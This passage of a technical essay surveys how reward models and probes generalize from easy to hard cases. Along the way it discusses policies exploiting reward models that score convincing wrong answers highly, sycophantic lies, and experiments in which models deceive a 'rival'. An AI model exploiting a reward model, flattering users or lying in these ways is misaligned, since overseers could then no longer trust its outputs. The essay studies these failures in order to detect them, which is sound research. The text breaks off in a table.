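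The worst result came when iterative DPO used all the questions, with only the reward model to score the hard ones. Accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%, or from 39 problems solved to 28. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.2%, so a team that looked only at the total would have missed the drop.

The reward model may have misjudged solutions to hard problems, and DPO may have trained the policy on its mistakes. But the run that had correct answers for the hard questions also fell, to 32, so the reward model's mistakes probably don't fully explain the drop. The paper's rule for forming pairs is also puzzling, because it requires the scores of two solutions to differ by more than 1. The reward model contributes between 0 and 1, and the answer key adds 0 or 1. Without a key, two scores can never differ by more than 1, so the hard questions would have supplied no pairs.

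PPO did solve more hard problems with the reward model (39 and 42) than with correct answers for every question (28 and 35). The researchers take this as a sign that supervision on easy problems can be enough. But the reward model may have helped more because it scores individual steps rather than just the final answer, whatever the level of its training problems. None of the PPO or DPO runs used a reward model trained on step labels from all five levels, which would have separated the two explanations.

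### Step-by-step verifiers on olympiad problems

Later work tested process reward models on harder mathematics. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions written by language models, and experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The problems come from four sources, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to two olympiad collections. The score combines two rates, a for the correct solutions that the verifier accepts and b for the faulty ones in which it finds the first error:

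score = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

It is low if either rate is low, so a verifier can't do well by accepting everything. The table adds a later model, with scores from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025):

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
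| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (later model) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| o1-mini (general model, prompted to check) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every verifier did worse as the problems got harder. The third verifier is the most informative because people labeled its training steps, and those labels covered only MATH problems. It lost 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH, while Skywork's lost 33. Zheng and colleagues suspect the automatic labels used to train many of the other reward models. Such labels often count a step as good if solutions that continue from it tend to reach the right answer. Better labels on moderate problems may therefore help on hard ones, although the verifiers also differ in other ways.

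Even o1-mini, which the researchers only prompted to check solutions, scored 11 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest, so missing labels don't explain all of the decline.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on MATH, beat a Skywork model of the same size on both olympiad sets. The researchers call this strong generalization from easier to harder problems, but the Skywork model was a weak baseline, scoring about 19 on each set.

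Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the test harder again in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of them asking for proofs, and collected 200 solutions from three of the strongest models of the time. Experts graded all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers on this task, scored 69.7.

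Besides being harder, the test used solutions from stronger models and stricter grading, which counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or lacked proper support. The drop in accuracy may therefore not be due to difficulty alone, but a reward model in use would face the same combination, so a similar drop there is a reasonable concern.

Weak verifiers failed by marking nearly every step as correct. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Since 58% of the steps were correct, its overall accuracy was about 61%, almost the same as the 62% in the example at the start of this section. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a verifier's failure to catch most errors.

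In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 general language models both to solve and to check more than 4,400 problems with known answers, and defined difficulty by how often the models succeeded. On harder problems, the verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Errors were harder to catch when a stronger model had written the answer. A reward model should therefore be tested on outputs from the policy it will score, and tested again when that policy improves. The results should show separately how often the reward model accepts good outputs and how often it catches bad ones, as far as the label format allows.

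Test problems also become less useful over time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that current models have effectively saturated two difficulty levels of an older benchmark, and that its harder problems have been public long enough that a verifier may have memorized their solutions. Using recent problems, like those in *Hard2Verify*, reduces this risk.

### A direct comparison from 2026

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, come closest to the full procedure. They trained one verifier on easy and medium geometry problems and others on a mixture that included hard ones. Each verifier then weighted the votes of 16 candidate solutions to each of 184 hard problems:

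| Method | Hard problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 42.9% |
| Verifier trained on easy and medium problems | 46.2% |
| Verifiers trained on easy, medium and hard problems (mean of three) | 53.4% |
| At least one of the 16 candidates is correct | 79.3% |

With majority voting as the baseline, training on the easier problems recovered 3.3 of 10.5 points, or 31% of the gap, far below the 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues found for question answering. The 31% figure is uncertain because the 3.3 points amount to six problems from a single training run. The mixture also had 1,682 hard problems on top of 1,656 easier ones, so some of its advantage may come from having more data.

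A larger verifier didn't make up for the missing labels. A 32-billion-parameter model with no training for the task reached 47.3%, well below the 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on the mixture.

Training on hard problems did not guarantee the same advantage on new ones. Yue and Qu also tested the mixed verifiers on 441 new problems, nearly all of which a reference solver had failed to solve. With the same type of policy, the verifiers beat majority voting by 8.3 points on the original hard problems and by 4.4 points on the new ones.

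Voting can also make a verifier look better than it is, because voting works best when the policy already finds the right answer often. On the new problems, weighted voting chose the right answer 76% of the time when at least three of the 16 candidates were correct, but only 5% of the time when just one was. With one correct candidate, a random pick would be right 6% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate (best-of-n) was right 15% of the time. So a developer should break down results by the number of correct candidates, and test best-of-n as well as voting.

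### What answer keys and expert agreement leave out

Most of these tests score a solution by its final answer, which becomes less reliable as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, experts found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. An answer key would mark these flawed solutions correct, so a reward model tested against the key could get full credit for approving them.

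Yue and Qu found even more flawed reasoning. They had GPT-5.4 check one solution with the right answer for each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it which answers were right. It judged that the given facts supported only 12 of the 195 derivations. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. The researchers selected these solutions in a particular way, so the figure doesn't apply to all correct answers.

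Experts can grade the reasoning itself, but this is slow. *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of work for 200 solutions, or about 2.5 hours each. At that rate, grading 362 pairs of olympiad proofs would take about 1,800 hours. A team may have time to grade only 91 pairs of proofs this difficult, which would give a wider confidence interval.

Expert labels also bring back the selection problem, because the test set can itself be filtered for agreement. Zheng and colleagues sent each case to up to five experts, who had the reference solutions, and kept the case only if three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions and acknowledge that these may have included the most challenging problems.

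These experiments also differ from training on confident labels because a cut-off at level 3 keeps every easier problem, including those with a wrong solution that would fool a hurried reader. A confidence filter tends to remove those cases, which are the ones that distinguish correct solutions from solutions that only look correct, so results for a level cut-off may be too optimistic. For a closer test, a team could have ordinary annotators judge pairs that already have reference labels, then train the reward model only on the pairs the annotators felt sure about and measure its accuracy on the rest.

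Even that test covers only cases that somebody can settle. The hard problems in all of these studies either have answer keys or can be solved by an expert with enough time, because otherwise nobody could count the errors. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. A team can at least report what share of its hard pairs experts couldn't settle. If that share is 30% and the reward model scores 62% on the rest, its accuracy on all the hard pairs could be anywhere from 43% to 73%.

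## Test which rule the reward model has learned

Suppose a test set holds 500 hard pairs with reliable reference labels. The correct answer looks better to a hurried reader in 400 of them, and the wrong answer looks better in the other 100. A reward model that always prefers the better-looking answer gets 400 right, or 80%. A second model that prefers the correct answer, except for random mistakes on a fifth of the pairs, also scores 80%. On the 100 pairs where the wrong answer looks better, the first model gets none right and the second gets about 80.

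A policy trained against a reward model that makes random mistakes has little to exploit, but if the reward model scores answers by how convincing they look, any convincing wrong answer earns a high score. To tell the two reward models apart, a tester needs pairs of answers that the intended rule and a likely substitute would rank differently.

### Build pairs that separate two rules

The tester first has to name a plausible substitute rule. One, suggested by the spot check of confident labels, is to prefer whichever answer looks better to a hurried reader. Another is to prefer the longer answer. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier count in which annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference data sets. Although that preference is mild, reward models trained on such data developed a strong link between length and score.

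Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test for length and formatting, and their design works for most substitutes:

1. Write a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same prompt, as alike as possible apart from the error.
2. Rewrite both in several styles. *RM-Bench* uses a short version, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and lists.
3. Check every version against a reference source, since a summary can drop the error or add a new one.
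4. Compare every correct version with every wrong version, and report the results separately according to which answer the style favours.

Three styles give nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the correct answer has the richer style, in three the styles match, and in three the wrong answer has the richer style.

One of their prompts concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct answer is one sentence long. The first wrong answer replaces the word "superposition" with "entanglement", and the second repeats that error and adds a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that people would choose the correct answer over the first wrong one 50.2% of the time, and the second wrong answer over the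 correct one 54.5% of the time. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the added remark raised it by 0.19.

Across the whole benchmark, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, chose correctly in only 46.6% of the pairs in which style favoured the wrong answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet later trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and then retrained it with different weights on the training pairs. The table compares their results with two invented reward models:

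| Reward model | Style favours correct answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: follows style only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Invented: judges correctness, random errors on a third | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The reweighting cut the gap between the first and third columns from 45 points to 17. A team that looked only at the final column would miss this, because the last three rows have nearly the same average. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles did not improve, so the reweighting made style matter less without making the reward model better at spotting errors.

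The researchers also chose the weights by estimating how each training pair affected performance on *RM-Bench*, so the benchmark was no longer an independent test. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. A developer who uses separating pairs to adjust training needs a second set for the final test.

A small set of separating pairs is enough to reveal a reward model that mostly follows the substitute. On 20 such pairs, random guessing would get 15 or more wrong only 2% of the time. Measuring a weaker influence takes a few hundred pairs.

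### Change the question and keep the answer

Another test uses existing answers to check whether a mathematics reward model's scores depend on the problem. They should if the model has learned to score solutions by whether they solve the problem, but the problem should hardly matter if the model has learned to score them by whether they read coherently.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether a reward model needs the question to score a solution. A policy generated 16 solutions to each problem in four sets of mathematics problems, and a small reward model selected the best one. The policy averaged 64.4% without a reward model, 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and solution, and 66.1% when it was given only the solution. They conclude that reward models mostly assess coherence, and that earlier work overstated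 the role of understanding the problem.

The best-of-16 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 16 candidates were attempts at the same question and a solution usually restates the numbers it works with. On such candidates, the rules "solves this problem" and "is a coherent solution" nearly always select the same one, so removing the question does little to separate them.

Changing the question distinguishes the rules better, because a coherent solution then answers the wrong problem. The researchers tried this too, by swapping questions between solutions and by replacing the numbers in a question with random ones. These changes moved the scores more than removing the question had, and the largest effect came from changing the numbers in grade-school problems. So the reward model did use the question when it contradicted the solution. The published comparison gives only the size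 of each change, not its direction, so a developer repeating the test should also check that the scores went down.

### Train on one task and test on another

Clymer and colleagues also looked for substitutes that are harder to foresee than length and formatting. In GENIES, they trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs, which they call distribution shifts. Each training set had about 650 examples. They built the main reward model by fine-tuning LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small number of added weights.

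Some shifts make the test very different from the training data, for example by moving from programming to US history, from English to Spanish, or from easy problems to hard ones. "Hard" here means that fewer people could judge the answers. The others check whether the reward model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one of these, the better answer is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test.

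As in the easy-to-hard tests above, a low score has to be compared with what the language model could achieve, so Clymer and colleagues use three accuracies on the test task:

- S is the accuracy after training on the other task.
- T is the accuracy after training on the test task itself, with the best method available.
- Z is the accuracy of the untuned language model, which simply picks the answer it finds more probable, averaged over the tokens.

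They then calculate two measures:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Elicitation is the share of what the model could get right that it did get right. Differential elicitation is the part of this that training added. The following results come from the paper's appendix, with both measures worked out from the three accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
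|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Answers that copy a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% | 44% |
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% | 19% |
| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 25% |
| Mathematics | Requests that mention a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% | −3% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% | −24% |

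Elicitation needs some care to interpret, because guessing scores above zero. For example, a coin toss has an elicitation of 50% on a task where T is 100%.

The reward model did well on many of the tasks that were merely different from those it was trained on. After training on programming problems, it reached 87% elicitation on US history and 96% on programs in an altered version of Python. After training on easy Raven matrices (pattern puzzles with a missing piece to find), it reached 75% on much harder ones. The paper gives this 75% once as accuracy and once as elicitation. The two would be nearly equal if T was close to 100%, as it was for most tasks. Either way, 75% is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

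The puzzles may also make the method look more effective than it is. They follow simple procedures, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can teach a network such a procedure from scratch. Other tests of moving from easy to hard examples had mixed results. Compared with the untuned model, training improved performance by 18% on everyday instructions but reduced it by 6% on programming problems.

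Reward models did much worse on the probing shifts. In one set of test questions, the instruction forbids something, such as answering in capital letters, but offers $100 for doing it anyway. Given one obedient and one disobedient answer, the model trained on mathematics preferred the disobedient one slightly more than half the time. For a model trained on a broad mix of instructions and exam questions, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 50%. Reward models also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones.

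These were often the same models that had done well elsewhere. The one trained on programming did well on US history but scored 42% when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues conclude that such models had learned to judge something that usually goes along with following the instruction, rather than whether the answer follows it.

### Why the errors resembled the untuned model's

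The reward models did well on tasks where the untuned language model already assigned the better answer a higher probability, and badly where it didn't. Across the shifts, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the untuned model's was 0.7. The reward models made the same choice as the untuned model on 70% of the test pairs, but chose the correct answer on only 66%. They were therefore better at predicting which answer resembled ordinary text than which one followed the instruction.

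The design doesn't make this inevitable. The layer that produces the score starts with random weights, so training with all the labels swapped would produce the opposite preferences.

Clymer and colleagues considered several explanations for the errors that the reward model shares with the untuned model. One is that the untuned model's weak tasks are just difficult, but T was close to 100% on most tasks and hardly correlated with the reward model's accuracy. Another is that the reward model learned to use probability as a cue, since the more probable answer was the better one in 78% of the training pairs for the very different tasks. If so, the two models should have shared more errors when the cue worked better in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. The last is that fine-tuning picks up features that were common in the original text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, more readily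 than rare ones. The researchers describe their evidence for this as weak.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide stronger evidence that the starting model matters. They trained reward models from two open language models, Llama and Gemma, with the same preference pairs and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama reward model ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma one did, and words about love and friendship lower. The untuned language models already differed in the same way.

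With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 pairs.

Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, so this experiment measures leanings, not errors. But it shows that two networks can learn from the same labels and still score the same outputs differently. A developer can use this by training two reward models on the same pairs, each starting from a different language model, and looking for answers that they rank in opposite orders. The labels didn't settle how to rank those answers, so they are good material for separating pairs. The method misses any wrong rule that both models share.

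### The fifteen hardest shifts

Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark of 15 varied and difficult shifts. A method that reached T on every shift would have averaged 48% differential elicitation. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 4%, although it scored 94% when the training and test data came from the same task. The best of the seven methods reached 12%, and its accuracy was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

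The figure for fine-tuning is low partly because the researchers picked shifts on which it did badly, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning fails in general. The more useful finding is that 94% accuracy on familiar data did not reveal these failures.

The best method, Mass Mean Shift, is a kind of probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes a text, and predicts a label from them. The network itself stays unchanged. Most probes are linear:

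score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores higher the further it lies in that direction. Mass Mean Shift finds the direction by subtracting the average activations for bad answers from the average for good answers.

Most of Mass Mean Shift's lead over fine-tuning came from one shift, in which the better answers were short in training and long in testing. Across individual shifts, Mass Mean Shift averages 15% and fine-tuning 8%, both somewhat higher than the headline numbers. Without it, the averages are 11% and 9%. Random guessing also did very well on that shift, at 52%, while fine-tuning gained nothing over the untuned model. This implies that the fine-tuned reward model had learned to pick the shorter answer and almost always did, even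 though that answer was now always wrong.

Increasing model size from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters raised accuracy on the very different tasks but brought no average improvement on the shifts that test for a wrong rule. The larger reward models also shared more of their errors with the untuned model. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.95 with those for the 30-billion-parameter model, so a developer can try a method on a smaller model first. These models are small by current standards, and 650 training examples are few, so the exact figures may not apply to a reward model trained today. But the style gap in the 2026 Gemma model shows that at least one substitute persists with much larger training sets.

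### Can a probe carry the right rule to harder questions?

Probe results are relevant to reward models because a reward model would be a linear probe if training changed only the extra layer that produces its score. So if probes trained on easy questions find a direction that also works on hard ones, the right rule is at least available for a reward model to learn.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with language models fine-tuned on 12 data sets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, and counted only the questions on which Alice's and Bob's answers would differ. A probe would pass this test if it had found the model's representation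 of the correct answer, and fail if it had learned to predict the model's output.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false answers above true ones. The best probes reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor in this comparison (0.53) to the ceiling (0.87). Probes on the middle layers did best. Activations in layers nearer the output depend more on the text the model is about to produce than on what is true.

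*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a similar result from re-examining probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probes reached 0.97 accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained on the same statements about numbers, but given only their wording, scored 0.49. Wording therefore can't explain the transfer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that how well a probe handles negation can depend on which layer it reads. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. A developer who tested only on simple facts would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

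*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the two-rules problem in a controlled experiment. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either one.

On rival cases, probes trained this way had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in one family of models, which is almost perfectly backwards, because they followed the required answer instead. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, so the information was there. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and the model could copy the bit from the prompt, so their success is weak evidence about harder forms of knowledge.

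The ally cases did not always lead to the wrong rule. Two models with the same starting point and task but different training settings produced probes with AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815. In another comparison, two probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally cases, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Harder tests for prompts and probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. They tested prompts and probes on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and did not train standard reward models. Most of their methods used no human labels. The most relevant one here is a probe trained on labels for easy statements, again about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied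 to harder tasks.

The first challenge was a distracting feature. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem, and the prompt included the remark "a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

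An average drop of 10 points understates the effect on pairs where the professor was wrong. The professor was right in about half of the pairs, and the remark presumably did no harm there. If so, accuracy must have fallen by at least 20 points in the other half. The two halves belong in separate columns, as with *RM-Bench*.

Another test used short political statements, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method tracked leaning. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy, including the probe trained on easy labels. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes found by one particular technique.

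*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a different 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Annotators' confident errors often take that form, so a developer should include a user's stated opinion among the substitutes to test.

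The second challenge was unbalanced data. In many safety tasks almost every available example is harmless, which is a problem for methods that must learn to separate good from bad without labels. Canavan and colleagues tested whether their methods could distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe trained on easy labels, which doesn't use those examples. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model.

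That result is striking because the probe had only seen labels on number comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter model, though, it scored only 0.67, while another method scored 0.75 on balanced data. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so part of the 0.87 could reflect who wrote the commands. The published figures do not rule this out.

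The third challenge was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give solutions very high or very low scores and put the political claims in between. They measured this as:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores / variance of all scores, with both sets weighted equally

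The measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the political claims all score close to the middle. Every method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. At 60%, if both sets have the same average score, the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. The methods were therefore nearly as confident about political questions, such as whether people should have a right to bear arms, as about mathematical ones.

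Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that some methods simply told the two data sets apart. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs could also behave better or worse than a probe, but the same test is easy to run on a reward model. If its scores differ as much on pairs that are a matter of taste as on pairs with a clear factual error, a large difference isn't evidence that the model has found an error.

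### Put some separating pairs into the training data

When a test shows that the reward model has learned the wrong rule, the obvious fix is to add labelled pairs on which that rule fails. Clymer and colleagues tried this by replacing a few of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task. Six were enough to change the results completely for most shifts, including the one that tests whether the reward model favours answers that copy a user's mistake.

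The length rule was harder to remove. The reward model trained on pairs where the better answer was shorter kept choosing the shorter answer even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule. Its training loss had fallen almost to zero, so it had fitted the exceptions too, and the researchers suggest that it may have memorized them instead of giving up the rule. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the repair has worked. Checking that requires new separating pairs, preferably on other topics and with the substitute in a different form.

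The repair also depends on correct labels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a substitute goal, and proposes training them on situations where the true goal and the substitute call for different behavior. It assumes a reliable reward in those situations, but concedes that in practice the reward may be wrong in such corner cases. For a reward model trained on confident labels, many of the pairs on which the intended rule and the substitute disagree will be ones that annotators got wrong or could not judge, so those pairs need reference labels.

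## Collect human labels on the hard cases

The tests described so far depend on reference labels for pairs that ordinary annotators cannot judge. *Hard2Verify* showed that expert labels are slow to produce. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore collect them for only a small part of the hard cases, and has to decide which pairs to ask about, whom to ask, and what help to give those annotators.

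### Asking where the reward model is least sure

In active selection, the developer uses the model's own predictions to choose which pairs people label next, usually those with predictions closest to 50%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the reasoning: these pairs are the most ambiguous, so their labels are informative. If the model already predicts 99%, a label will probably just confirm that prediction.

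Asking people to label the pairs a reward model is least sure about works badly when the model was trained on confident labels. People often can't judge those pairs either, so much of the labeling budget goes on "cannot tell" answers. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes the trade-off: people probably find decisions hardest when they are close to switching from one option to the other, but an observer can't fully identify their preferences without seeing some of those decisions. Selecting pairs that the model scores almost equally also misses those on which it is confident but wrong, such as when it scores a polished wrong answer far above a better one.

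Experiments give little support for choosing by uncertainty. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing two responses per prompt from a pool written by 30 language models. A language model then judged which response was better. The table shows how far a reward model trained on the resulting pairs improved on its starting score in the RewardBench 2 test:

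| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 |

The researchers treat differences under 2 points as noise, so choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing pairs at random. The best results came from choosing pairs with a large gap in quality, which people can usually judge easily. Choosing such pairs may raise an average score efficiently, but the average doesn't show what happens on hard cases.

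*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rule while training policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Random choice worked just as well, and the rule took about 20 times as long per cycle. Here too, models supplied the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced preferences, and none of its active methods beat the same method with random choice.

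Until better evidence appears, the safer default is to draw pairs at random within each row of the audit table, taking more from the rows that matter most. Random draws also give an unbiased estimate of how often annotators cannot answer.

### Allowing for annotators who cannot answer

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, designed a selection method for annotators who sometimes decline to answer. Adapted to preference pairs, it works like this:

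1. List candidate rules for which response is better, and candidate patterns for which pairs the annotator skips. Give each one a starting probability.
2. For every unlabelled pair, average over the candidates to get p, the chance that an answer would favour response a, and s, the chance of no answer.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest score:

   score = 1 − s² − (1 − s)² × (p² + (1 − p)²)

4. If an answer arrives, raise the probability of the rules that predicted it and of the patterns that expected an answer. If none arrives, leave the rules unchanged and raise the probability of the patterns that expected a skip.
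5. Repeat until the budget runs out. A skipped pair costs as much as an answered one.

The score is the chance that two outcomes drawn from the predictions differ, where each outcome is a, b or no answer. It is zero when the annotator is certain to skip.

A simpler version multiplies the expected information in an answer by the chance of getting one. Expected information here is the same score with s set to zero. Three invented pairs show the difference:

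| Pair | p | s | Information if answered | Information × chance of an answer | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two recipes | 90% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Two short legal answers | 70% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Two long proofs | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

With ordinary active selection, the developer would ask the annotator about the proofs and get an answer one time in ten. The legal answers rank highest on both of the other scores. The full score is higher than the simple one because it also counts what the developer learns about the annotator's habits.

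The price of a label also matters. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes dividing a query's usefulness by its cost, and an extension called proactive learning, which chooses the annotator together with the case. Suppose an ordinary annotator charges $2 to look at a pair of proofs and answers 10% of the time, while a specialist charges $30 and answers 90% of the time. On average, each answer costs $20 from the ordinary annotator ($2 / 0.1) and about $33 from the specialist ($30 / 0.9). The specialist charges 15 times as much per pair, but each answer costs only about 1.7 times as much and is more likely to be right.

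Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on text classification with simulated annotators. When the annotator skipped the hardest examples, the method beat random choice and ordinary active selection only if the skipped share was between 20% and 40%. Outside that range, no active method had much advantage over random choice. The method did much better when it started with a good estimate of what the annotator would skip, which is a reason to log every "cannot tell" from the first day. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found in simulations that letting people report indecision made learning much faster than forcing a choice, which is another reason to offer a "cannot tell" option.

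The method assumes that every answer given is correct and that skipped cases are never labeled. It therefore saves money by avoiding the cases this annotator can't judge, but it doesn't fill the coverage gap. To fill it, the developer has to make those cases answerable.

### Send people the cases where they beat the AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, each with a reference label from high-quality human raters. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. People recruited online, with no special skill in fact-checking, judged the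 same sentences.

Overall, the AI rater was right more often than the people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the people did better, so the researchers gave those to people and left the other 1,638 to the AI:

| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
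| AI for 1,638, people for 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI for 1,638, people with AI-gathered evidence for 280 | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combined results may be slightly too good.

The figures also imply that the AI rater made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it kept, about three quarters of all the mistakes left in the best arrangement. No person would review them under this routing, so a team that uses it should also send people a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

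### Show the evidence and leave out the verdict

The researchers then varied what the AI rater showed people, using a separate group of about 72 for each version. On the 280 sentences, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other version gave a statistically significant improvement. Splitting the results by whether the AI's own verdict was right explains why:

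| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
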